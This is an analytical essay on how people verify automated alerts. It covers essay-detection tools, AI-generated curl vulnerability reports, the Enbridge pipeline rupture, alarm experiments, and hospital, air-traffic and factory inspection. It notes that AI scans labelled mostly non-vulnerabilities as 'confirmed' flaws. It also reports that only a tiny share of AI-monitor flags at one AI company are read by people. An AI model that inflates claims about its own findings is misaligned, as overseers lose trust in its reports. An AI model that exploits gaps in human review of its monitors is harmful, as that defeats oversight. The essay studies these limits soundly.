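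Even a poor AI can be useful if people can verify its answers. In one example, a person who classifies 80% of images correctly gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always recognise when the AI is right, and otherwise does the task alone, the pair is right 82% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80). The inspector gets no such benefit from the 99% monitor that shows nothing, and adds nothing to the monitor's work.

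The thesis draws on research on groups. The psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos found that a group tends to adopt a correct answer when one member can demonstrate it to the others. This requires that the members share a system of concepts and have enough information, that those who couldn't solve the problem can recognise a solution, and that the member with the answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Maths puzzles usually meet these conditions, unlike questions of taste. With an automated alert, the inspector has to do most of the demonstrating.

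The strongest reply to Fok and Weld is that an explanation can expose a bad reason even when it can't prove the right answer. If an AI flags a scan for lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good grounds to distrust it. Fok and Weld accept that this sometimes helps, but give two reasons why it often doesn't. An AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. And when its reason is bad, its answer may still be right, so the person still has to solve the problem from scratch.

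The second of these reasons matters less when faults are rare. Once the inspector has discredited the reason for an alert, the odds of a fault fall back towards the base rate. If only one case in 1,000 is faulty, the inspector can often reject the alert without solving anything. This works only if the monitor flagged the case for the reason shown. Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's actual reasoning largely irrelevant to a single decision, but an inspector who rejects alerts this way depends on it.

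### Copied essays and AI-written essays

Universities have used two kinds of alert from Turnitin. One comes from its text-matching tool, which compares an essay with a database of existing texts and shows matching passages and their sources. A teacher can open a source and put the two passages side by side. Common innocent explanations, such as a properly cited quotation, are usually visible on the page, and the check takes a few minutes.

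Turnitin's other tool estimates how much of an essay AI wrote. It can also flag particular passages, so its alerts may include a location and a type of fault. But the teacher has no source to compare the passage with, because a chatbot usually writes new text instead of copying. A passage that a student wrote in a style that the detector flags as AI would look much the same as a generated one. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research that found such detectors unreliable and biased against students whose first language isn't English.

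Several universities have dropped AI detection but kept text matching. Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 and told instructors that the plagiarism software would remain (Davis, 2026, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*). Arcadia University did the same in June 2026. Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) announced that the university would disable AI detection from January 2026.

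Reasons other than verifiability could also explain this. Arcadia University objected to a new contract that let Turnitin use student papers to develop its products. The University of Cape Town's deputy vice-chancellor said that detectors produce both false positives and false negatives, the Cape Times reported in *UCT discontinues AI detection tools including Turnitin's AI Score* (2025). But text matching also flags innocent passages. Teachers can probably tolerate those errors because they can see them by reading the passages, whereas a false AI score may lead to a misconduct hearing with nothing on the page to refute it.

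Some teachers see the loss of the detector as a problem. The WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) includes the concern that some courses cannot reduce written assignments or hold more assessments in person. In those courses, a score could still help a teacher decide which students to ask about their drafts, and the drafts and the conversation would then be the evidence.

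Text matching is also limited because it finds only copied text. The University of Westminster says its value is diminishing now that students can generate original text. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) announced the end of the whole licence, citing the university's budget, privacy, equity and how well the software works.

Statistics from a detector are no easier to check than its individual scores. Turnitin (2026) reported that about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 were more than 80% AI-generated, up from 3% when it launched the detector in 2023. The two figures come from different versions of the detector, and nobody can confirm either by reading the essays, though the rise may well be real.

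### Reported flaws in curl

A software developer can check a report of a security flaw more easily when it includes a reproduction, which is a script or input that makes the program misbehave. The developer can run the reproduction and see whether the fault occurs. Without one, the developer has to work out from the code whether the fault is possible.

It takes much less effort to write a convincing report of this kind than to reject it. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay for reports of security flaws. According to LWN, a news site about free software, they offered $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), announced that payments would stop on 31 January 2026. LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes his complaint about a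 large number of worthless submissions, some of which took "a long time to debunk".

Stenberg had tried asking people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning them didn't work either, because they could open new accounts. These measures dealt with where a report came from, which doesn't show whether it is correct. Some AI-assisted reports were good, and *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes an account in which Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections.

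Reports from stronger AI models have since given the curl team different problems. In May 2026 the team received a scan of its code by Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic had at first released to only a few organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team agreed with one, which it rated low severity.

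Three of the other four findings described shortcomings already covered in curl's documentation for programmers. The code might behave just as the scan described and still contain no vulnerability, but an inspector needs to know what curl's users have been promised to see this. According to the scan's notes, the AI had rechecked every finding against the source code, but the innocent explanation appeared only in the documentation.

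In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the team another 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with reproductions. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's initial verdicts, shown here beside its verdicts on the earlier scan.

| Team's verdict | Mythos scan, May 2026 | OSS-Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
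| Total claimed as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

In the November batch, 41 of the 45 alerts (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. Reproducing a problem can show that a program misbehaves, but usually not whether the misbehaviour matters for security, which depends on who could trigger it and what harm they could do. Deciding that is partly a matter of judgement, and the curl team had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Under the old threshold, more of the alerts might have counted as vulnerabilities.

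Even with reproductions, the reports took work to check. Stenberg spread them over several days to protect the team, and complained that AI-written reports are far too long. One of the 45 had the problem backwards, and accepting its suggested fix without checking would have introduced the vulnerability it described into curl.

### The pipeline rupture at Marshall

On 25 July 2010 an oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. Alarms went off at once in the control centre of its owner, Enbridge, in Edmonton, Canada. The staff took more than 17 hours to realise that the pipe had broken, and restarted it twice in that time. About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, 81% of which the staff had pumped in during the restarts.

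*Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the rupture of an oil pipeline. Enbridge's leak-detection software compared the expected flow in the pipe with the metered flow and raised an alarm when the two differed too much. A leak could cause such a difference, but so could "column separation", in which a bubble of vapour forms in the pipe and holds up the oil. Column separation is usually harmless, and operators clear it by pumping in more oil.

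Minutes after the rupture, an analyst decided that column separation had caused the alarm. The alarm then cleared, which seemed to support him, but these alarms always clear after a shutdown because the oil stops flowing.

When the staff restarted the pipeline the next morning, the leak alarms came back. A second analyst called them false because the software was unreliable during column separation. However, any large loss of oil, including through a hole in the pipe, would also make the software indicate column separation, so that indication did not rule out a leak.

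A commentary in Maclean's, *It took controllers in Edmonton 17 hours to turn off the flow of an oil spill in Michigan*, blamed alarms that were too unspecific. They were certainly vague, but the staff could have checked them against other evidence:

- Column separation usually occurs where a pipeline changes height, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat.
- The alarm history showed only three column separations on this pipeline in the previous year, none of them near Marshall.
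- During the first restart, oil was entering the pipe at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after nearly an hour only 71,000 gallons had arrived at the other end.
- A shift leader estimated that the pipe would take 20 minutes to refill. After that time, the pressure at Marshall was still almost zero.

As the second analyst pointed out, the missing oil could have been refilling an empty stretch of pipe rather than leaking, but then the pressure should have recovered. One operator suspected the leak during the first restart, when he told a colleague that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking".

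The staff met the first condition for verification, and the terrain, history, volumes and pressure mostly met the second. The third was in doubt because few of the staff had ever dealt with a rupture, and the NTSB found that the supervisor who approved the second restart lacked the technical knowledge to question the analyst. Enbridge had also not trained the staff to work as a team. Its staff had made the same mistake in 1991, when they attributed the signs of a rupture in Minnesota to column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour.

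In effect, the staff judged the alarm by its track record. In the Inside Climate News article *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice— During 2010 Michigan Oil Spill*, a pipeline consultant estimated that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. If that is about right, someone who can see only the alarm would usually be correct to dismiss it. But the Enbridge staff had much more information, and company rules required them to shut the line down if they couldn't explain a problem within 10 minutes.

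The simplest check was to send someone to look. On the morning after the rupture, a little over two hours after the second restart ended, a shift leader asked a regional manager whether to have someone walk along the pipe near Marshall. The manager said he didn't think so, because nobody had phoned to report a smell. People near Marshall had been calling the emergency services about a smell since the previous evening, but no one had told Enbridge. About an hour after the manager's reply, a gas company worker called to say that oil was running into a creek. The clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time the NTSB published its findings.

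## Whether inspectors check at all: false alarms, effort and workload

Inspectors may choose not to verify an alert even when they can. Checking takes time from other work, and if most alerts are false, inspectors will usually find nothing wrong.

### When a check pays

At each alert, the inspector can comply, ignore it, or check it before deciding. The best choice depends on the predictive value (p), the cost of missing a real fault (M), the cost of acting on a false alert (F) and the cost of a check (c). If a check always gives the right answer, the average costs per alert are:

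- ignoring: p × M
- complying: (1 − p) × F
- checking: c

Checking is therefore cheapest when p lies between c/M and 1 − c/F. If a check costs $10 and the other costs are those used earlier ($1,200 for a missed fault and $50 for acting on a false alert), checking is cheapest at predictive values between 0.8% and 80%.

| Predictive value | Ignore | Comply | Check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
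| 0.5% | $6 | $50 | $10 | Ignore |
| 8.3% | $99 | $46 | $10 | Check |
| 50% | $600 | $25 | $10 | Check |
| 90% | $1,080 | $5 | $10 | Comply |

A more expensive check narrows the range from both ends. If a check costs $40, it pays only between 3.3% and 20%, and above $48 it never pays.

The inspector's mistakes also narrow the range in which checking pays. The inspector in the running example confirms 80% of correct alerts and 5% of false ones, so the average cost of checking becomes c + 0.2 × p × M + 0.05 × (1 − p) × F. With a $10 check, checking now pays only when between about 1.3% and 13% of alerts are correct. Above 13%, acting on every alert is cheaper, because each correct alert the inspector wrongly rejects costs $1,200.

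An inspector with no way to check should comply if p is above F/(M + F) and otherwise ignore the alert. That threshold is 4% with these costs, but it would be 50% if both errors cost the same.

### Responding without a way to check

People who have experienced many false alarms may respond slowly to later ones or ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The effect is often partial. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so took an all-or-none approach.

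Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 75% of them, they will be right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Someone who responds to every alarm will be right 75% of the time.

Manzey and colleagues studied these strategies in four experiments with 256 people, using the simulated chemical plant described earlier. Participants gained two points for deciding correctly whether to rework a container, lost two for deciding wrongly, and earned 1.5 points for each correct order of chemicals. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were correct. Participants first practised with feedback, and the experimenters then told them how often the system was right.

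In one experiment, 56 people had no way to check the alarms. Average response rates rose with the share of alarms that were correct and looked much like probability matching, but individuals differed widely. In the three groups where at most half of the alarms were correct, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some but not others, and three responded to nearly all. In the two groups where 70% or 90% of the alarms were correct, 16 of the 21 participants responded to nearly every alarm.

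Even the people who responded to only some alarms mostly didn't match their response rate to the share of alarms that were correct. They responded to 20% of alarms when 10% were correct, and to 66% when half were correct. When 30% were correct, they responded to 47% on average, which did not differ significantly from 30%. But that group included only five such people, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

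Ignoring alarms was a sensible way to score points in this experiment. The two errors carried the same penalty, so the best policy was to ignore every alarm when fewer than half were correct. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the other task, and participants in the groups with low predictive values completed more orders. Wickens and Colcombe found the same pattern with student pilots. As their alerting system became more prone to false alerts, the pilots complied with it less but did better at a task like flying.

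Ignoring an alarm does not necessarily show distrust. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, analysed response rates and trust ratings from what appears to be the same group of 56 people. Participants responded more often when they believed that more of the alarms were correct, and their stated trust did not explain this link. Trust was lowest when half of the alarms were correct and somewhat higher when only 10% were, perhaps because people could then predict that an alarm would be false.

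In a real plant or aircraft, a missed fault may do far more harm than a false alarm. If so, ignoring alarms is a mistake even when most are false. Manzey and colleagues recommend that operators in such settings be clearly instructed to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots are for collision warnings. They suggest automating the response when more than half of the alarms are correct and nobody can check them, since people would respond to nearly all of them anyway.

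### What changed when people could check

In the next experiment, 80 people could check an alarm by opening a picture of the container that showed conclusively whether the alarm was correct. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Participants checked nearly all alarms even when only 10% were correct. No one in the groups whose alarms were correct 10% or 30% of the time ignored 90% or more of the alarms. The 10% group made the right decision on 98% of alarms. The 90% group mostly complied without checking and made the right decision on 87%, slightly less than if it had complied every time.

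Participants checked more often than was best for their scores. In the experiment without checks, people in the groups with low predictive values completed an order about every ten seconds, so someone who spent eight seconds on a check lost roughly 1.2 points in orders. A wrong decision about a container left a participant four points worse off than a correct one, because they lost two points instead of gaining two. Given these losses, checking improved expected scores only when between about 30% and 70% of alarms were correct. People in the 10% group who checked nearly everything would have scored more by ignoring every alarm.

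In the groups where at most half of the alarms were correct, being able to check them reduced the other work participants completed from 75 orders to about 61 per block of 100 containers.

Participants also checked far more often in the group whose alarms were right 10% of the time than in the group whose alarms were right 90% of the time, even though both rates leave the same uncertainty and the penalties were equal. They seemed more willing to rework a sound container than to let a faulty one through. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story may have made misses seem worse, or that people may feel more comfortable making a mistake by following a machine's advice than by ignoring it.

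To see whether effort would discourage checking, the experimenters had another 60 people inspect two readings instead of one, which took about 14 seconds. Each check now lost them about two points, so in terms of points it was hardly worth checking at any predictive value. People checked slightly less often overall, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

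Workload had a larger effect. Another 60 people had the eight-second check but also had to exchange coolant in the plant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Those whose alarms were correct 10% of the time ignored most of them, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. Those whose alarms were correct 70% of the time mostly complied without checking.

| Way to check | Other tasks | People | 10% of alarms correct | 30% or 50% correct | 70% correct | 90% correct |
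|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Orders | 56 | Mostly ignored | Mixed | Mostly complied | Mostly complied |
| Picture, about 8 seconds | Orders | 80 | Mostly checked | Mostly checked | Mostly checked | Mostly complied |
| Two readings, about 14 seconds | Orders | 60 | Mostly checked | Mostly checked | Mostly checked | Mostly complied |
| Picture, about 8 seconds | Orders and coolant | 60 | Mostly ignored | Mostly checked | Mostly complied | Mostly complied |

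The busy participants followed the cost rule more closely than the others did, but the rule favoured ignoring alarms only because a miss cost no more than a false alarm. Someone who learns to save time by ignoring alarms at a real plant might let through a fault that costs thousands of times as much as a check.

People were probably more diligent in these experiments than they would be at work, because the picture was always conclusive and the main part of each experiment lasted less than half an hour. Acting on an alarm also took only a click or two. At work it may mean shutting down a line, so people there might comply less readily than the 90% groups did.

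### Misses, perceived risk and silent monitors

An inspector also has to decide what to do when the monitor raises no alert. Psychologists use the term "reliance" for doing nothing because there is no alert. Reliance matters only where the inspector can look at unflagged cases.

In the chemical plant experiment, participants who had the eight-second check and one other task never checked the system's green lights when 98% of them were right, but checked about 40% of them when 93% were right. The busier participants checked only about 9% at 93%. A few misses can therefore lead inspectors to check unflagged cases, but only if they have time.

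In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification*, Wiczorek and Meyer tested whether perceived danger makes people check more. They asked 72 students to look for the digit 3 in blurry images shown for one second. An aid labelled each image as containing the target or not, and the students could answer at once or give up two points to see the image again for three seconds. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a conclusive second look raised the expected score whenever a student was less than 90% sure.

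Half of the students believed they were screening for cancer, and the others believed they were sorting two types of tissue. Both tasks awarded the same points, but students given the cancer story took more second looks, especially after the aid reported no target. Nearly all of this difference came from students whose aid was prone to false alarms, who took the most second looks of any group under the cancer story and the fewest under the tissue story.

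In this experiment, false alarms seem to have made people more careful when a mistake sounded dangerous and less careful when it didn't. There were only about 12 students for each combination of aid and story, so the result needs to be replicated. The students also disliked misses in general. Even when the aid was right 80% of the time whichever answer it gave, they took more second looks after "no target" than after "target".

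People who have to compensate for an unreliable alarm have less attention for other work. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ adaptation to imperfect automation*, gave students a flight simulation in which they watched engine gauges while doing two other tasks. Some students had no alarm on the gauges, while others had alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of faults, depending on the group. Every alarm improved detection, but students with the least sensitive one had to watch the gauges more closely and did relatively worse at one of the other tasks. These results fit an earlier review of 22 studies, which estimated that automation does more harm than good when it is less than about 70% reliable.

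### Control rooms, hospital wards and prescriptions

Experiments last minutes, but people at work deal with alarms for whole shifts. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, reports that control rooms in the process industries, such as chemical plants and refineries, average two to four alarms every ten minutes, or 144 to 288 in a 12-hour shift. Under EEMUA 191, a guide that the British safety regulator endorses, fewer than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable. The average rate is two to four times that level.

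A count of alarms doesn't show how many were useful, and operators disagree about which ones were. Atkinson had qualified operators go through the same simulated plant failures and rate each alarm as calling for action, calling for a check, merely worth noting, of little use or a nuisance. In one simulation, 13 operators rated 28 alarms. For one alarm, two operators said it called for action, three said it called for a check, three said it was worth noting and five said it was of little use. The operators' agreement score was about 0.18, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

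This low agreement makes it risky to use complaints about useless alarms as a measure of a plant's false alarm rate. It also casts doubt on the plant's safety calculations. According to Atkinson, these calculations often count an operator's response to an alarm as making the plant ten times safer, without real evidence.

Operators in some control rooms can check an alarm quickly. Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, observed six operators who managed the power supply for railways in London. They were usually busy with something else when an alarm sounded, such as arranging for a maintenance team to work safely on the track. Their four screens repeated much of the same information, so they compared screens to confirm an alarm. After a circuit breaker failed, for example, they could compare the displays for alternating and direct current to see how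 far the failure extended. Such a comparison is a real check only if the displays draw on different sensors, because a faulty sensor that feeds both would produce the same error on each.

Hospital alarms can be so frequent that checking each one is impractical. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported on 31 days of alarms from five intensive care units. Each bed produced an average of 187 audible alarms a day. The researchers examined more than 12,000 arrhythmia alarms and judged 89% of them false. At that rate of audible alarms, a nurse with two patients would hear about 187 from their monitors in a 12-hour shift. Checking them all at one minute each would take more than three hours.

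Studies of prescribing usually count overrides, where a doctor dismisses a computer's warning about a drug and prescribes it anyway. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. But an override may be the right decision. A warning that two drugs interact is of little use to a doctor who has already lowered the dose and ordered blood tests.

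In a 2014 study, Karen Nanji and colleagues assessed whether doctors at a large US medical centre were justified in overriding medication alerts when prescribing for outpatients. The doctors overrode just over half of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers examined a sample of these overrides and judged 53% appropriate, with the share ranging from 12% for warnings about patients' kidney function to 92% for warnings about allergies.

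If that 53% held for all the overrides, doctors wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all the alerts. This can't be worked out from the override rate alone. A hospital where doctors override 90% of alerts could have fewer wrongful rejections than one where they override 50%, if most of the first hospital's alerts are pointless. The differences between types of alert also suggest that doctors weren't dismissing them all for the same reason. They were usually wrong to override alerts about kidneys but usually right to override those about allergies, perhaps because they knew the patient had taken the drug safely before.

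### Air traffic control and the missing cry-wolf effect

Air traffic controllers get many unnecessary alerts, but there is only weak evidence that this makes them miss real ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration investigated after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, matched radar data and voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may soon come too close, and 178 warnings that an aircraft was too low.

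| Type of alert | Controllers | Alerts with no response |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | En route, between airports | 62% |
| Conflict | Near airports | 44% |
| Low altitude | En route, between airports | 91% |
| Low altitude | Near airports | 61% |

None of the alerts without a response involved an operational error, such as two aircraft coming closer than the rules allow. In 67% of the conflicts that controllers responded to, they had acted before the alert. About a third of conflict alerts were so brief that either the controller must have already dealt with the problem or it must have resolved itself. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that between 81% and 87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, which correctly follow the software's rules but give the controller no useful information. They resemble the "benign triggers" that security analysts complain about.

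A missing response is weak evidence that an alert was unnecessary. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used the percentages in the table to estimate how many alerts were unnecessary. But the recordings capture only what controllers said and did, so they can't distinguish a controller who ignored an alert from one who checked the screen, saw that the aircraft would pass safely and rejected the alert without saying anything.

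The absence of errors is somewhat better evidence, though also limited. At least 267 conflict alerts got no response. Even with no errors among 267, the true error rate could be as high as about one in 90, which would be alarming in air traffic control.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested more directly for a cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and classified 47% of the alerts as false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, or more cases of aircraft coming too close. Controllers had again often acted before the alert. There was no sign of the widespread ignoring of alerts that Manzey and colleagues saw when people could not check. However, five facilities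 are too few to rule out a modest effect, and they may have differed in other ways, such as how busy they were.

The difference probably arises because controllers watch the aircraft on radar whether or not there is an alert, so they often know whether an alert is true before it appears and can check the rest with a glance. The harm from a collision would also vastly outweigh the effort of a check. When c is tiny and M is enormous, the cost rule favours checking even if almost every alert is false. A nurse who has to walk to another room spends much more effort on each check, and a participant in the experiment without pictures could not check at all.

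Conflict alerts in West African upper airspace are an extreme case of false alarms. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covered 315 alerts over 11 months, of which experts judged 313 false. The predictive value was about 0.6%, but there was only about one alert a day, so checking each one would take very little time. Controllers may still stop believing the alerts are worth checking. The study warns that where the alert sounds the same as other alarms, controllers might disregard those as well.

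Manzey and colleagues found that people who could check alarms quickly and conclusively still ignored most of them when they were busy and few alarms were correct. A controller who usually checks every alert might also ignore most of them during a storm, when many aircraft need new routes at once. A comparison of facilities over ordinary days would probably not detect this. Researchers could use eye-tracking, as Onnasch and colleagues did in their flight simulation, to record where controllers look in the seconds after an alert and compare quiet periods with busy ones.

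## How accurate inspectors are, and how that is measured

An inspector can check an alert and still reach the wrong verdict. Inspectors' error rate is hard to measure because routine workplace records leave out most of their mistakes.

### What a company can't see in its own records

In the running example, the inspector confirms 72 of the 90 correct flags and about 50 of the 999 false ones. Suppose the company keeps only the inspector's verdicts and nobody looks at anything else.

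| | According to the verdicts | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the stream | 122 | 100 |
| Monitor's sensitivity | 100% | 90% |
| Predictive value of a flag | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Correct flags wrongly rejected | 0 | 18 |
| False flags wrongly confirmed | 0 | 50 |

The monitor appears to catch every fault because the 10 it missed are in records that nobody opened. Statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when people mainly check the cases that a test flagged, so they rarely find the ones it missed. For example, doctors seldom biopsy patients whose scans looked normal, so scans seem to miss fewer cancers than they do.

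The inspector appears perfect because the company has no standard of truth other than the inspector's own verdicts. Retraining the monitor on these verdicts would also teach it to miss the faults that the inspector overlooks.

Suppose the company now pays an expert to recheck all 1,089 flags. The expert finds the 18 wrongful rejections and the 50 false confirmations, which corrects the predictive value to 8.3%. But the monitor's sensitivity still appears to be 100%, because the expert, like the inspector, checked only flagged records.

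Some workplaces don't have even a first human verdict on most flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at the AI company Anthropic read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts its monitors flag each week.

### Ways to uncover the mistakes

The most direct remedy is to open a random sample of the unflagged records and weight the faults found there. If an auditor opens a tenth of the unflagged records and finds one fault, and the flagged records contain 90, the company might count 91 faults and report a sensitivity of 99%. But the one fault in the sample represents about ten among all the unflagged records, so the sensitivity is about 90 out of 100, or 90%.

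Random samples give imprecise estimates of sensitivity when faults are rare. An auditor who checks 1,000 unflagged records and finds no faults can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a fault rate of 3 in 1,000. That rate would mean nearly 300 missed faults and a sensitivity of 23%. If the sample contained one fault, the best estimate would be 99 missed faults and a sensitivity of 48%. Auditors can get a more precise estimate from the same number of records by drawing mostly on those that scored just below the monitor's threshold and again weighting the results.

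Another remedy is to seed the data with known faults and see whether the monitor and the inspector catch them. Because the faults are already known, nobody has to search for the ones that were missed. If the monitor flags and the inspector confirms 40 of 50 seeded faults, their combined detection rate is about 80%, although with so few seeds it could be anywhere from 67% to 89%. To measure false confirmations, the company instead plants flagged records that it knows to be sound.

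Seeded faults are informative only if they resemble real ones. As described earlier, a program that locates mistakes in AI agents' records did far better on seeded faults than on real ones, and people may do the same. Inspectors may also learn to recognise seeded faults. Seeding also makes a larger share of flags correct, which may change how people judge them. In the running example, 50 extra faults would raise the predictive value of a flag from 8.3% to about 12%.

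A company can also have a second person review the same cases without seeing the first verdict. In a blind review, the second person also doesn't know which cases the monitor flagged. The company therefore has to mix flagged and unflagged cases, because a reviewer who receives only flagged ones knows the monitor flagged them all.

Two independent reviews can also be used to estimate how many faults both inspectors missed, using a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two inspectors each find 72 real faults among the flags, and 58 of these are the same. The second inspector found about 80% of the first inspector's faults. If the second inspector also found about 80% of all the faults, the total is about 90.

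This assumes that the two inspectors' misses are independent. Suppose that 10 of the 90 faults are invisible to everyone, and each inspector finds 72 of the other 80. Both will find about 65 of the same faults, and the estimate will be 80 faults, because the method can't count faults that no inspector can see.

Factories have long used a simpler measure of inspector accuracy. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate*, a post on a manufacturing blog, gives a formula by the quality engineer Joseph Juran. It divides the number of real defects an inspector found by that number plus the defects a later check finds in the items the inspector passed. Juran put the accuracy of inspecting every item at about 87%.

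The formula overstates inspectors' accuracy, because check inspectors miss errors too. In the running example, a check inspector who caught 80% of the 18 wrongful rejections would raise the first inspector's score from 80% to 83%. The formula also leaves out good items that the inspector rejects.

Some missed faults eventually cause visible harm. A crack can grow until the part fails, and stolen data may appear for sale after an intrusion. Such harm is good evidence of a fault because it doesn't depend on the monitor or the inspector, but it can take years to appear, and some faults never cause any. Acting on an alert can also destroy the evidence. If an engineer replaces a suspect part and nobody examines the old one, the company will never learn whether the alert was correct.

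### Visual inspection in factories

To test factory inspectors, researchers usually use items whose defects they already know, which avoids both problems. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) summarises work going back to the 1950s. Error rates of 20% to 30% are common, and inspectors miss defects more often than they reject good items. Performance differs greatly between inspectors and isn't stable over time.

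See, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, then ran an experiment with people who inspect parts for nuclear weapons. She planned to use inspectors with at least a year's experience and train them until they were 90% accurate. They would judge 100 foil tabs used in detonation components, rate their confidence in each verdict, and then judge another 40 tabs that an earlier inspector had been unsure about. Early in the study, inspectors spent about a minute on each tab.

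In See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. The detection rate was only a little above the industry average of 80%. The rate of false rejections was unusually high for this kind of work, perhaps because people who inspect nuclear weapons would rather scrap a good part than pass a bad one.

A rejection from these inspectors is weak evidence of a defect because it multiplies the odds of one by only 2.4 (85% divided by 35%), compared with 16 for the inspector in the running example. If they judged the 1,089 flags at the same rates, they would correctly confirm about 77 real faults and wrongly confirm about 350 sound records as faulty. Real faults would make up 18% of the confirmed flags, up from 8.3% of all flags.

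Having a second inspector recheck the doubtful parts was neither effective nor efficient in See's full results, despite an early impression that it might improve accuracy. This may be because inspectors were often confident when they were wrong, so the worst mistakes never reached the second inspector.

In the early results, accuracy also ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect. An average can therefore hide a defect that inspectors nearly always miss, and a company that seeds only the easier types won't discover it.

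Inspecting an item has two difficult steps, finding the suspicious spot and deciding whether it is a defect. See, Drury and colleagues report in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that people are worse at the first step. This suggests that alerts that name a location could help, since they leave the inspector only the decision, although inspectors can still get that wrong.

Nondestructive testing, which looks for flaws in a part without damaging it, gives some idea of how often inspectors find them. In liquid penetrant testing, a dye seeps into cracks and shows them as marks on the surface, which the inspector has to interpret. See and colleagues report detection rates of around 50%.

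Software that marks possible flaws in test data comes closer to producing alerts than the dye does, because the dye's marks involve no decision that something is wrong. In her 2015 dissertation, the psychologist Marija Bertovic studied people using such software and found that they accepted some of its mistakes and rejected some of its correct marks.

Measuring accuracy also requires a clear definition of a fault. PharmTech (2010) describes a drug company whose inspectors had no standard for spots on vial stoppers. They began to reject any dot they could see, including some that their supervisors couldn't see even when the inspectors pointed to them. The company then set a minimum size and gave everyone a card to compare spots with. Within one shift, the share of stoppers with spots that counted as defects fell back to between 2% and 5%, though the inspectors' eyesight hadn't changed. Their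 accuracy couldn't be meaningfully measured until the company had decided what a defect was.

### Baggage screeners and explosives alarms

At airports, software can analyse the X-ray image of a bag and draw a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. In most countries that use such software for cabin baggage, a flagged bag goes straight to a second search, where staff open it or test it for traces of explosives. In some countries, the screener first looks at the framed area and decides whether the alarm is correct.

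Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested how well 122 professional screeners inspected simulated X-ray images, some of which contained guns, knives, complete bombs or bare explosives. A bare explosive has no wires, battery or detonator and often looks like a harmless lump of organic material. Three simulated detectors flagged possible bombs and explosives at different rates. *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA, gives the details.

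| Simulated detector | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Alarms that were correct | Alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Typical, but active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

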